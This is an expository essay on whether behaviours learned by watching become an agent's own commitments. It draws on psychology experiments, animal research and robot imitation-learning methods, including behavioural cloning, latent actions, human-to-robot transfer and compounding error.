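# Do behaviours learned by watching others become an agent's own commitments?

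## What it would take for a watched behaviour to become one's own

Observational learning is learning by watching what others do. Psychologists contrast it with enactive learning, in which the learner acts and experiences the consequences. Learning by trial and error risks bad outcomes early on, before the learner knows what each action does. Watching others can prevent some of them. In an example from *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value*, a hungry animal looks where others are feeding and saves the energy of sampling each spot itself. Machines also learn from people. Engineers train robots on recordings of people doing chores, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to write by predicting text that people have written.

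If a child and a household robot watch a woman wipe the kitchen table after dinner, and each wipes a table the next evening, nobody could tell from that evening alone what either had learned. The child may now like a clean table, want the woman's approval, or enjoy the movement. The robot may have a routine that works on this table but fails on the neighbour's. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to change the conditions and observe them again.

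### What the child and the robot have to go on

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. The robot's policy is a program, usually a neural network, with camera images going in and motor commands coming out. Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, a survey of robot and software imitation, write down two common ways of shaping it. In reinforcement learning the agent acts, receives a reward (a number that scores what happened) and changes its policy so as to collect more. Formally, it looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

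Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t the agent's action, r the reward, and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Behavioural cloning uses no reward. It takes recorded pairs of a situation s and the demonstrator's action a, and looks for the policy π with the lowest average value of

−log π(a | s)

which is small when the policy gives a high probability to whatever the demonstrator did.

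The cloning formula gives a robot a perfect score for matching the woman's movements, whatever they were for, and doesn't measure whether the table is clean. The reinforcement formula can reward the robot for a clean table, but it doesn't refer to the woman, so the robot may end up wiping in a way that no person would. Neither formula by itself describes a learner that adopts someone else's aim.

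Cloning also needs the demonstrator's actions, which a film of a woman with a cloth does not contain. Burnwal and colleagues describe one way to get them: a person moves the robot's arm through the task while the robot records its own joint angles and torques. This yields first-person data, meaning observations and actions in the learner's own format, as if the learner had acted. The child has no such data, because he saw the woman from across the kitchen and had no access to the commands her brain sent to her arm. A record made from the outside like this is called a third-person demonstration. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) set out the contrast for machines, on the grounds that first-person demonstrations are hard to collect and that people manage without them. He and Xu (2026) point out in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that raw video of people still contains no robot actions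 and no measurements of contact, such as how hard the hand pressed.

### Three checks

Here, a commitment is a disposition that persists when the demonstrator is absent, the setting is new and the incentives have changed. The word implies no promise and makes no claim about consciousness. Copying without such a disposition is mimicry. The agent must keep pursuing whatever the behaviour was for. A robot that wipes the air where a table used to stand is persistent in a way, but it fails this test because it is not pursuing a clean table. Sometimes the action is itself the point, as with a bow or a grace before meals, and the agent must then keep performing the action.

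Social psychologists have long tested whether a person's influence lasts once that person is gone. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) looks back on an experiment he published in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as someone with power over rewards, as attractive, as credible or, in the control condition, as none of these. The students then reported their attitudes three times: under the speaker's surveillance, unobserved but with the speaker in mind, and with neither. The change in attitude depended on surveillance for the powerful speaker and on having the speaker in mind for the attractive one. For the credible speaker it depended on neither, which Kelman calls internalisation. These students heard an argument and did not watch a task, so the experiment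 is not direct evidence about imitation. It does suggest that a test of whether a watched behaviour has become the agent's own may need the demonstrator to be out of mind as well as out of the room.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained an artificial agent at Google DeepMind to imitate an expert. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and earns a point for each sphere it enters in the right order. It isn't told the order, but a scripted expert knows it. The researchers calculate how much the agent improves on its solo score when the expert stays throughout and when the expert is removed halfway. They divide each gain by the expert's score and average the results. An agent that scores nothing alone, but matches the expert while following it, gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. If it can also continue just as well after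 the expert leaves, it gets 1. During training the measure first rose to 0.75, and approached 1 only later, when the agent had learned to remember.

Continuing a behaviour alone is still not enough to make it the agent's own. When the expert took a wrong route and then vanished, the same agent kept following that route, even though it lost a point for each wrong sphere. Bhoopchand and colleagues also could not tell whether their agents had memorised a path across the terrain or the order of the spheres. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the expert leaves while keeping their order the same, which would be a change of setting in the sense meant here.

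*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a related procedure from animal research called contingency degradation. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the food starts to arrive whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, because its pressing depended on a link between the action and the result, and it kept track of whether that link still held. So if a watcher drops a learned action in a new setting where it no longer serves the goal, that can count in favour of commitment.

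Incentives need a separate check because a behaviour may last only as long as it is rewarded. A child who gets a sweet each time he wipes the table may stop when the sweets stop, or when someone offers two sweets for leaving the crumbs. Robots have another form of this problem. He and Xu note that a fixed behaviour can conflict with a new reward. The classic laboratory procedure is devaluation, in which the experimenter makes the reward less valuable, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill, and sees whether the animal still works for it. Devaluation changes the value of the goal, while the check on incentives mostly leaves the goal alone and changes what else is on offer.

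*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025), a review of how people and animals come to want things, describes a devaluation study that shows how such a test can mislead. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then fed one group until they were full. While the lever gave no food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it did give food, the full rats stopped after a few trials. Rigoli interprets this to mean that they had eaten this food only when hungry and had to learn that it was now worth little to them. A learner that has not yet experienced the new incentive may persist out of ignorance, so a fair test has to give it that experience.

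A behaviour can be an agent's own even if the agent would give it up for a good enough alternative. A child who wipes the table without a reward, but would leave it for a trip to the zoo, may still care whether the table is clean.

### Being able to and tending to

A failed check can also mean that the learner lacks the ability. If the neighbour's table is too high for the child, he will leave it dirty even if he wants it clean. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its propensity (what it tends to do), and argue that capability alone does not explain or predict behaviour.

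One way to separate a model's inclinations from its abilities is to make the tasks easy. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions simple enough that a language model's ability should hardly matter. Each question has three answers. A model that leans one way (towards risk, say) should choose one, a model that leans the other way should choose another, and the third is bad enough that a model answering at random will lose points on it.

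Skill and tendency also affect success differently. The chance of success rises with skill, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, reckless agents and overly cautious ones both choose badly among gambles. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model success as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising at the lower limit of the tendency's suitable range and the other falling at the upper limit. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and skill and tendency together predicted it better than either alone. The researchers had used instructions to push the models towards each tendency, so the result supports their measurement method more than any conclusion about dispositions that models learn from demonstrations.

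We need to test first whether the child can wipe the neighbour's table when asked, and then whether he does it unasked.

### The action, the known goal and the adopted goal

When a child does what he watched a woman do, he might have learned her action, learned what she was trying to achieve, or adopted her goal as his own.

*Social learning in humans and other animals* distinguishes emulation from imitation. An observer who emulates takes only the goal from the demonstrator and works out the actions alone, while an observer who imitates takes both the goal and the sequence of actions. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* recounts a well-known experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király in which 14-month-old infants did one or the other depending on the circumstances. The infants watched a woman switch on a light panel with her forehead. When her hands had been free, they used their foreheads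 too. When she had wrapped herself in a cloth that covered her hands, they used their hands. The usual interpretation is that infants take account of the woman's goal and of what kept her from using her hands.

Producing the same result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a watcher might reproduce the lit panel without any thought about what the woman wanted. *The direct perception hypothesis* raises this possibility for emulation in general. The best counterevidence in that paper comes from 18-month-olds who completed an action after watching someone try and fail to do it, so they had seen no finished result to reproduce.

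Even so, someone can know another's goal without sharing it, as a goalkeeper knows that the striker wants to score. In Rigoli's account, a decision draws on a transition function, which holds beliefs about what leads to what, and a reward function, which holds how much each outcome is worth to the decision-maker. Watching can improve the beliefs without changing how much the watcher values each outcome. When a watcher comes to value an outcome because someone else pursued it, the reward function has changed. Rigoli calls this imitative incentive learning.

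An experiment in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* shows how people can use what they learn by watching to satisfy their own tastes. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from behaviour to the reward behind it.) Forty-three people watched an agent choose between slot machines that dispensed three foods, one of which the participant liked best and one least, but never saw which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose for themselves, knowing that one of those trials would count at the end. Participants could use the agent's choices to work out which machine tended to give which food, and then choose the food they preferred without having to adopt the agent's preferences.

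### The blue lever and the red lever

A small example distinguishes these possibilities. A watcher sees a demonstrator press a blue lever and get a token that buys nothing. The demonstrator then leaves, and the watcher gets a turn with the blue lever and a red one, able to reach both and see what each gives. In both versions of the example, the red lever now gives the token. The blue lever gives nothing in the first version, and in the second it gives one coin, which the watcher has some use for.

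| What the watcher acquired | Token moves to red, blue gives nothing | Red gives the token, blue pays one coin |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Presses blue | Presses blue |
| Knowledge of the goal only | Expects the demonstrator to press red, but has no reason of its own to press either | Presses blue, for the coin |
| The goal itself | Presses red | Presses red if it values the token above a coin, otherwise blue |

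Moving the token shows whether a watcher has copied the action or adopted its goal. Several experiments use similar tests. In *What do you focus on?*, a manikin can travel by boat or car to a bed or a chair. The experimenter can swap the locations, so a participant who saw the manikin take the boat to the bed must choose between taking the boat and reaching the bed. Rigoli sketches a version in which the watcher sees someone press a lever to get a visual cue, then gets a chain that produces the same cue when pulled.

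The closest human counterpart to the levers is an experiment in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019). Participants watched a demonstrator choose among slot machines that paid out coloured tokens. Only one colour was worth anything at a time, and only the demonstrator knew which. One machine was out of order on each trial, and which one varied, so repeating the demonstrator's choice and going for the valuable colour could lead to different machines. In each of two groups of 30, both the demonstrator's past actions and the colour those actions implied was valuable helped to predict what participants chose.

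Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, drew a sharper contrast between copying a mentor's choices and inferring the mentor's goal. In their fishing game with 226 adults, a mentor twice took a boat with a 20% chance of catching the valuable fish, because the only other boat had no chance. Between those two choices, the mentor took a boat with an 80% chance. The participant then chose between the 20% boat and the 80% boat. Copying favours the 20% boat, and inferring the goal favours the 80% boat. On average, 62% of these choices fitted goal inference. But the same fish earned a reward for both mentor and participant, so participants already had a reason to want it. The result therefore doesn't show whether they adopted the mentor's goal or only recognised it.

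Offering a coin for pressing blue helps test whether a watcher has adopted the demonstrator's goal of getting the token from red or merely knows about it. If the token is worth v to the watcher and the coin is worth c, the watcher presses red when v is greater than c. For someone who merely knows the goal, v is zero, so they press blue for any useful coin. An adopter values the token but may value the coin more. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a similar case, in which an agent with a liking for red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the agent choose wrongly, but if the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong one. In the same way, an adopter who values the token at half a coin will press blue, as would someone who never wanted the token. One blue press therefore does not rule out adoption, and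 an experimenter would do better to start with a very small payment and raise it until the watcher switches.

With the coin on blue, a watcher who copies the action and one who knows only the goal both press blue, so the test can't distinguish them. Putting the token back on blue and the coin on red would distinguish them, because the copier would still press blue while the other would press red to get the coin.

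A red press can also have other explanations. The watcher may have liked shiny tokens all along, which a comparison group that never saw the demonstration would reveal. Or the watcher may want the token only as a means to something else, such as sweets or praise. Rigoli finds this second difficulty in most experiments where the watcher sees someone else rewarded, including Albert Bandura's studies of children and a doll. The children in those studies already wanted the rewards, so they may have learned how to get them without acquiring a new goal.

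## Turning another's behaviour into one's own actions

Suppose the household robot has a film of the woman wiping her table, shot from across the kitchen. To copy her, it has to overcome three problems. At the table, the robot's camera will show a different view, with its own arm in front. The film doesn't include the woman's motor commands, and the robot has a gripper instead of a hand. Engineers began with simulated agents that faced one or two of these problems at a time, and their methods vary in how much of the learner's own experience they need.

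### Viewpoint

The method in *Third-Person Imitation Learning* builds on an older one, in which a classifier (a network that sorts its inputs into categories) predicts from an agent's behaviour whether the agent is the expert or the learner. The learner gets a high reward when the classifier labels it as the expert. It practises by trial and error while the classifier continues to train, and ideally its behaviour becomes so similar to the expert's that the classifier does no better than chance. The older method fails when different cameras film the expert and the learner, because the classifier can then tell them apart by the background, whatever the learner does.

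The remedy is a second classifier, which guesses which of the two set-ups an image came from. Both classifiers work from the same features, a list of numbers that a shared network F computes from each image o. The first classifier, R, compares the features of two images four time steps apart and guesses the label c, expert or not. The second, D, guesses the label d, the set-up. Training minimises the sum, over all images, of

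CE(R(F(o_t), F(o_{t+4})), c) + λ CE(D(G(F(o_t))), d)

CE is cross-entropy, the −log penalty from behavioural cloning, applied here to the probability that a classifier assigned to the right label. G leaves the features unchanged when the network computes its guess, but reverses the correction that training sends back from D to F. So D keeps getting better at recognising the set-up, while F changes to make that harder. λ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the set-up. If it is too low, the camera can still be identified from the features, and if it is too high, F destroys information that R needs.

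If one camera had filmed only the expert and the other only the learner, hiding which camera was used would also have hidden who was skilled. The researchers therefore also filmed an unskilled agent with the camera used for the expert.

They tested the method on three small simulated tasks. In the first, a point moved to a target on a plane, and the camera angle and the target's colour differed between expert and learner. In the second, an arm with two joints reached for a target, and the arm's length differed too. In both tasks, the expert's and learner's camera angles were about 40 degrees apart. The third task was to balance a pendulum, and only the pendulum's colour differed. The researchers had also tried changing the camera angle in this task, but the method failed because, without a target in the picture, the features left after the hiding carried too little information.

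With those settings the learner found reasonable policies in all three tasks, but it did not do well in any of them without the second classifier. A policy trained on first-person demonstrations failed badly when the researchers simply moved it to the other viewpoint. On the point task, the final reward fell steadily as the two camera angles moved further apart.

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, took a different route and used it on a real robot. Two people with smartphones film the same scene from different places. A network f turns each frame into a short list of numbers, and training pushes it towards

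‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

where a and p are frames that the two phones took at the same moment, n is a frame from a slightly different moment, and α is a safety margin. Take someone pouring a drink. The two views of one moment look different but have the same amount of liquid in the cup. Two neighbouring frames from one phone look almost the same, but the liquid has risen a little. To satisfy the inequality, the network has to keep track of things like the liquid and ignore things like the camera angle.

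The robot then needs just one video of a person pouring, from any angle. It learns the movements by trial and error, and its reward at each moment depends on how closely the network's encoding of its own camera image matches the encoding of the corresponding video frame. The reward depends on matching the whole demonstration frame by frame, including the result in the cup, so a robot that poured faster than the person would lose reward even if it filled the cup just as well.

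Both methods are now mostly of historical interest. He and Xu recount that since 2022 roboticists have come to rely on pretraining one large network on mixed data and then adapting it to a particular robot. But the early systems are worth remembering because the learner used the film as a standard for judging its attempts and found the actions by moving its own body.

### Missing actions

Trial and error is slow, and on a real robot it can break things. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, moved most of it to a time before the demonstration. Their agent first moves at random and records what happens: it was in state s, it did a, and it ended up in state s′. From these records it learns an inverse dynamics model, which estimates

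P(a | s, s′)

or how likely it is that action a led from one state to the next. Training picks the model that gives the highest probability to the actions the agent really took. When a demonstration arrives, without actions, the agent runs the model over each pair of successive states and fills in the likeliest action. It now has pairs of states and actions, and it can do ordinary behavioural cloning.

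The model describes the agent's body and doesn't depend on any particular task. For a simulated arm that reaches for a target, Torabi and colleagues gave the model only the arm's part of the state, without the target's position. An agent can therefore learn once how its arm works and use that knowledge for many demonstrations.

The amount of random movement this took depended on the body. The cart balancing a pole needed 1,000 steps, the small car driving up a hill 2,000, the reaching arm 5,000 and the four-legged walker 500,000. With ten demonstrations, the agent did about as well as rival methods that had seen the demonstrator's actions, except with the car, where it did worse. Two rival methods that practised after the demonstration needed at least 40 times as many steps of experience to match the agent's performance.

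The tasks left out the other two gaps, though, because each demonstration was a list of exact positions and speeds, which a camera does not provide, and the demonstrator had the same simulated body as the learner. Learning from random movement is also limited, since an agent moving at random will seldom reach the states an expert passes through. When Torabi and colleagues let the agent try out its copied policy and retrain the model on what happened, its estimates of the demonstrator's actions improved, and so did its performance. Wrong estimates train the policy on wrong actions, and small mistakes can accumulate once it acts.

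So the agent needed first-person experience before it could learn from watching. Torabi and colleagues modelled this on people, who they assumed already know a great deal about moving their own bodies when they watch someone else. Sermanet and colleagues used a similar method to make a robot copy a person's posture. The robot learned to predict its own joint angles from pictures of itself. Because their network produced similar numbers for people and robots in similar poses, the robot could then look at a person and work out which joint angles to adopt. OpenAI later applied an inverse dynamics model on a large scale in Video PreTraining, a system that learned to play the computer game Minecraft from online videos.

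### Latent actions

An inverse dynamics model of this kind needs records of real actions from the start, whereas methods that use latent actions need them only at the end. These methods learn a code for whatever changes between two successive frames of a video. One network takes both frames and produces a short code, z. Another takes only the first frame and z, and has to predict the second frame. Because z is short, the first network must use it for what the second can't predict from the first frame alone. If only an arm moves in the video, z comes to represent the arm's movements, even though nobody has labelled the arm for either network.

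Next, a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame, which is behavioural cloning with codes in place of actions. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the last step of the standard procedure, in which a decoder learns to translate codes into motor commands using a small set of recordings that include actions. An early version, *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), had the agent try actions for a limited number of steps to find out which action matched which code. Both methods use the learner's own actions, but only late in training and in small amounts.

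But arms are seldom the only things that move. If a dog walks through the kitchen while the woman wipes the table, the dog may change more of the picture than her hand does. The second network has to predict the dog as well, so the code fills with information about the dog. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) calls changes that don't depend on the agent's state or actions exogenous noise, and cites earlier work in which the codes captured the noise in preference to the action when the noise varied more.

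*Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that, in simulated control tasks, moving backgrounds cut the performance of a standard latent-action method by a factor of 2.7, or 4.4 when the camera position and colours also varied. A version that first split the picture into objects did about 50% better than the standard method in both conditions, so part of the loss is avoidable.

Real action labels help more if they come early. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), supplying the true actions for as little as 2.5% of the data while the networks were learning their codes for actions improved later performance by an average factor of 4.2. Usually the labels are added only after the codes are learned, so nothing in the earlier training favours encoding relevant movements, such as a hand's, over irrelevant ones, such as a dog's.

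Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation from Heterogeneous Demonstrations using Grounded Latent-Action World Models*, also introduced the labels early. Their system is meant to give two actions the same code if they have the same effect on the surroundings, whichever body performs them. One network infers codes from changes in the picture for all the data, and another infers them from the target robot's real commands. Training pulls the first network's codes towards the second's wherever both are available. For each task they used 100 demonstrations from the target robot with actions, and 400 without actions from a simulated hand-held gripper floating in space. They report an average improvement of 48% in task success, but the system only had to cope with a missing arm, not with a human hand.

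Some evidence comes from real video of people. He and Xu describe LAPA, a system that learned latent actions from internet and human video and then trained on a small set of labelled robot data. It beat a leading robot model trained on true actions throughout. He and Xu add that such comparisons don't show how much the latent actions contributed, because they compare whole systems with different data and training.

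### A different body

A good enough camera and software can measure a person's hand movements, which removes the need for codes. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) took this approach at the robotics company Physical Intelligence in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Their model, π0.5, had already learned from a large collection of robot recordings, most made by people steering robots by remote control, and the researchers then treated humans as another kind of robot.

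People wore a high-resolution camera on their heads and, in most of the experiments, small cameras on their wrists. They did each task repeatedly and kept their hands in view. Software reconstructed the movement of the head and the positions of 17 points on each hand in three dimensions. The researchers used the points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger to compute the hand's position and orientation. They treated changes in these as the action, just as they treated the gripper's movement as the action for a robot. They left out the opening and closing of the hand because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand has opened around an object, so the model learned when to open and close its gripper from robot data alone.

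Annotators also described each short step in words. The model trained on both the descriptions and the movements, so that it could name the next step before carrying it out. The human recordings totalled 14 hours. In the final training, half the data showed people doing the new task and half showed robots doing the most similar task in the existing collection. Each test covered something that appeared only in the human recordings.

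| Task | What only the human recordings showed | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack (success rate) | The kitchen used in the test | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying the top of a dresser (success rate) | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table (score for objects put in the right place) | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs into two cartons (sorting accuracy) | Sorting the eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

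The robot data showed how to pick up an egg and put it in a carton, but it included no examples of robots sorting eggs. A robot trained on that data put eggs into the cartons at random, and 57% of them ended up in the right one. After training on the human recordings, it placed four more eggs correctly on average, having learned a sorting rule that no robot in its training data had followed.

These gains depended on what the model had learned beforehand. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data, and with one also trained on data from many other kinds of robot. Human recordings brought no benefit to the models trained on none or a quarter of the variety. On the dresser task, they did not help up to the halfway point and may even have done harm. With three quarters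 or more, the gains were substantial, and they were largest for the model trained on other robots. Without the human recordings, models performed about the same at egg sorting however varied their earlier robot training was.

Kareer and colleagues also looked at how the models represented human and robot recordings internally. In a model without robot pretraining, the two formed separate clusters, which came to overlap as the pretraining grew more varied. They suggest that varied experience leads a model to represent an action independently of the body performing it. That fits the results, though they didn't change the overlap independently to see whether transfer followed. The robot case resembles the inverse dynamics model in one respect, since here too the learner needed a lot of experience with robot bodies before it could use someone else's behaviour.

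In the egg and table tasks, the model produced movements without first naming a step, so the improvement can't have come only from better verbal plans. For the spice rack and the dresser, the researchers tested human data for planning and movement separately and found that using it for both worked better than using it for either alone. When only the planning used human data, the movements didn't always follow the plan. The robot sometimes put a necklace in the dresser organiser when told to put it in the jewellery box. When only the movements used human data, the planning got stuck and kept calling for a spice bottle the robot had picked up long before.

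Human recordings were nearly as useful as recordings from the target robot for the egg and dresser tasks. But for clearing the table, the score was 25% with human data alone and 65% with data from the robot itself.

Kareer and colleagues recorded people with a body-worn camera rather than from across a room. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, a survey by Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), contrasts the two views. A worn camera moves with the wearer's attention and usually has the hands and the object near the centre of the picture, while a separate camera shows the whole body and the surroundings. Kareer and colleagues also added wrist cameras where the robot has them, measured the movements and had people describe the steps. These choices bring the recordings close to first-person data, and remove most of the viewpoint problem and much of the problem of missing actions before learning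 starts. The results are good evidence that a skill can pass from a human body to a robot body, but we can infer much less from them about what a robot could learn by watching from a distance.

### More video, or just one

V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model, learned from ordinary internet video without action labels or tracked hands. He and Xu call it the strongest case for using such video. It trained on more than a million hours of video, then on under 62 hours of robot movements without task labels. It could then plan how to pick up and put down objects with robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. V-JEPA 2 is a world model, which predicts what will happen next, and the robot training enabled it to predict the results of a given movement. It therefore learned a transition function in Rigoli's sense, but someone must still give a planner its goal. The result gives no reason to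 think that the model adopted the aims of the people in the videos.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested in *EgoStudy* whether more human video makes better robots. They held the robot data fixed and varied the human data from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours of video from head-mounted cameras. They trained two kinds of model, a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which predicts future video along with the actions, and measured how well each predicted the movements in robot recordings it hadn't seen.

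Predictions of where the wrist would go improved steadily. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error fell by 20.2% for the first kind of model and 18.8% for the second. On recordings from simulated kitchens, it fell by 14.6% and 9.6%. Predictions of how the wrist would turn and what the fingertips would do showed no consistent improvement. Yuan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Errors in tracking a hand from video can obscure small movements more easily than large ones, and a human hand and a robot hand may need different adjustments to keep hold of an object once the fingers touch it. Better tracking would therefore solve only part of the problem, because it would help recover the missing actions but wouldn't remove the differences between the bodies.

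Variety also mattered here, since training on a single source of human video gave 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of training on a comparable amount from several sources. Videos cut into complete actions and captioned in detail worked better than uncut videos or ones with two-word captions. So the useful recordings again came with a good deal of human explanation.

The gains in actual performance were modest. After further training on robot data, success in the simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. Each figure comes from 240 trials, so a difference of five or six percentage points could easily be luck for either model alone. That both models improved is some evidence that the gains are real.

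Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, gave a robot a single human video of a task it had never done. The robot first estimates how far along the demonstrated task it is. It then predicts what its own cameras should see next if it continues as the person did, and finally works out the movements that would produce that view. The middle step turns the person's behaviour into what the robot itself should see, which accounts for differences in both viewpoint and body. The full system succeeded in 62% of trials on new tasks, 43 percentage points more than the best rival that also worked from one video. A version that went straight from the video to movements succeeded in 34%, and the best model trained further on 50 robot demonstrations of each task reached 56%.

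The system's ability to learn from one video in about 29 seconds depended on extensive earlier training, so it was not learning purely by watching. It first trained on 193,462 robot recordings covering 229 tasks, with one robot's performance serving as the demonstration for another's. It then trained on 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. Without the robot stage, the system performed poorly because there were too few human pairs.

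The robot consults the video as it works and its network stays unchanged, so it does not absorb the new skill as a child might. It can store the video and find it again when the task comes up, so the person needn't return, but it would lose the skill if someone deleted the file. Chen and colleagues consider the unchanged network an advantage, because further training on a new task made other models worse at tasks they had already mastered. The most robust of those models kept only 43% of its earlier performance. It is still an odd case for the question of whether a behaviour has become the agent's own, because the robot no longer needs the demonstrator but uses the demonstration at every step.

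### How well controlled the evidence is

He and Xu graded the evidence for transfer in robot learning by taking one claim from each of 185 papers and checking what the paper had compared. In a controlled comparison, the two conditions differ only in what is supposed to transfer, such as the human data, and have the same amount of data or practice on the target robot. Of 28 claims about transfer from humans to robots, 18 were backed by a controlled comparison. For the other ten, the researchers ran their own comparison but also changed something else, such as the size of the model. Only one of the 28 papers also reported how much its results varied between trials or training runs.

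That is a weaker record than for robot learning in general, where 145 of the 185 claims were controlled, and much weaker than for transfer between tasks, where 36 of 38 were. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the 185. They chose the papers themselves, one person did most of the grading, and the grading stopped in July 2026, so the figures are a rough guide to the field. *EgoStudy*, which came out later, is better controlled than most because it fixed the amount of robot data and repeated its training runs with three random starting points.

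A controlled comparison can show that human data made the difference without showing what the robot learned from it. Kareer and colleagues tested their robot in scenes that were new to it, but the human recordings came from the same home, so the robot did not have to carry the behaviour to a setting the demonstrator had never been in. Chen and colleagues did test their robot in such a setting. Its performance fell by 6 percentage points when the scene was replaced, by 4 with unfamiliar objects, and by 9 when a person moved an object while the robot was working. This is the best evidence here that a robot can still use a skill learned from a person when the setting changes.

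None of these experiments changed the incentives. The robots that learned by cloning acted without a reward, so they had no incentive to abandon the task. The 78% therefore measures how well the robot sorts when no reward favours doing something else. To test the robot under a competing incentive, an experimenter could continue training it with a reward for filling cartons quickly, regardless of egg colour, and lay out the eggs so that sorting took longer. If the robot kept sorting even though this slowed it down, the experimenter could raise the reward to see when it stopped.

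## Why a copied policy can fail outside what was shown

Suppose the household robot has learned to wipe tables from recordings of someone who does it well. One day it pushes the cloth too far and knocks over the salt. Nobody in the recordings did this, so the robot has no example of what to do next. It is off-distribution, meaning in a situation unlike those in its training data.

Some of these failures happen because the robot only watched, but others could just as easily happen to a robot that trained on recordings of its own past work and got no feedback on its new attempts.

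### Small mistakes that add up

Say a job takes T steps. At each step the robot makes a mistake with probability e, as long as it is in a situation that the demonstrator also got into. In the worst case, the robot is lost after its first mistake and gets every later step wrong too. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sketches the calculation. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is

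e(1 − e)^(t−1)

and it costs the robot that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. When T times e is small, it is roughly the chance of making any mistake at all, and a mistake wastes about half the job on average. Multiplying the two gives about T²e/2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives T²e as the upper limit on the extra penalty from cloning when the penalty for each step is at most 1. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 wasted steps out of 100, and the calculation above gives 4.9. About nine in ten runs contain no mistakes, and the rest go wrong about halfway through on average. If mistakes didn't lead to more mistakes, the expected number over 100 steps would be 0.1.

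Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), is designed to get close to that figure. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations and then acts on its own. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The learner adds these answers to its data, trains again on everything, and repeats. In the kitchen example, the robot would spill the salt and the woman would show it how to clean up.

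The extra cost is then at most

u T e + a constant

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Spilt salt is easy to put right, so u is small. If a mistake ruins the rest of the job, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's limit is no better than the one for cloning. With u = 1 and the constant left out, the limit in the example is 0.1.

Comparing 10 with 0.1 overstates DAgger's advantage, because e has a different meaning in each formula. For cloning, it is the error rate in situations the expert reaches, while for DAgger it is the rate in situations the learner reaches, which may be messier and harder to learn. Still, Ross and colleagues found that DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

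Compounding error comes from learning on a fixed record and then acting without correction, whether the record shows another agent or the learner itself. If the robot trained on recordings of its own best evenings, they would contain no spilt salt either.

### When the penalty shrinks and when it grows

The T² penalty is less general than it once seemed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied how much a learner loses after training on n demonstrations, counting whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner and the expert go through the same situations until the learner first disagrees. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, so the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. Cloning with the −log penalty makes that chance shrink in proportion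 to 1/n, however long the runs are.

A run with a disagreement can cost at most R, the largest total reward available in one run. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss is no more than

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. T doesn't appear. If each step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows with T instead of T². If only the final result counts, the loss doesn't grow with length at all. The older formula still holds for a given e, but it allows for the worst arrangement of mistakes, in which they are spread over as many runs as possible.

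The result holds only if the learner uses the same network at every step and its possible policies include the expert's. If it needs a separate policy for each step, the quadratic penalty can return, and DAgger can help. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T² even when the learner may ask questions. Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walker and an Atari game and found that longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss. But they gave the imitator the same type of network as the expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy, whereas a robot copying a person may be unable to represent the person's.

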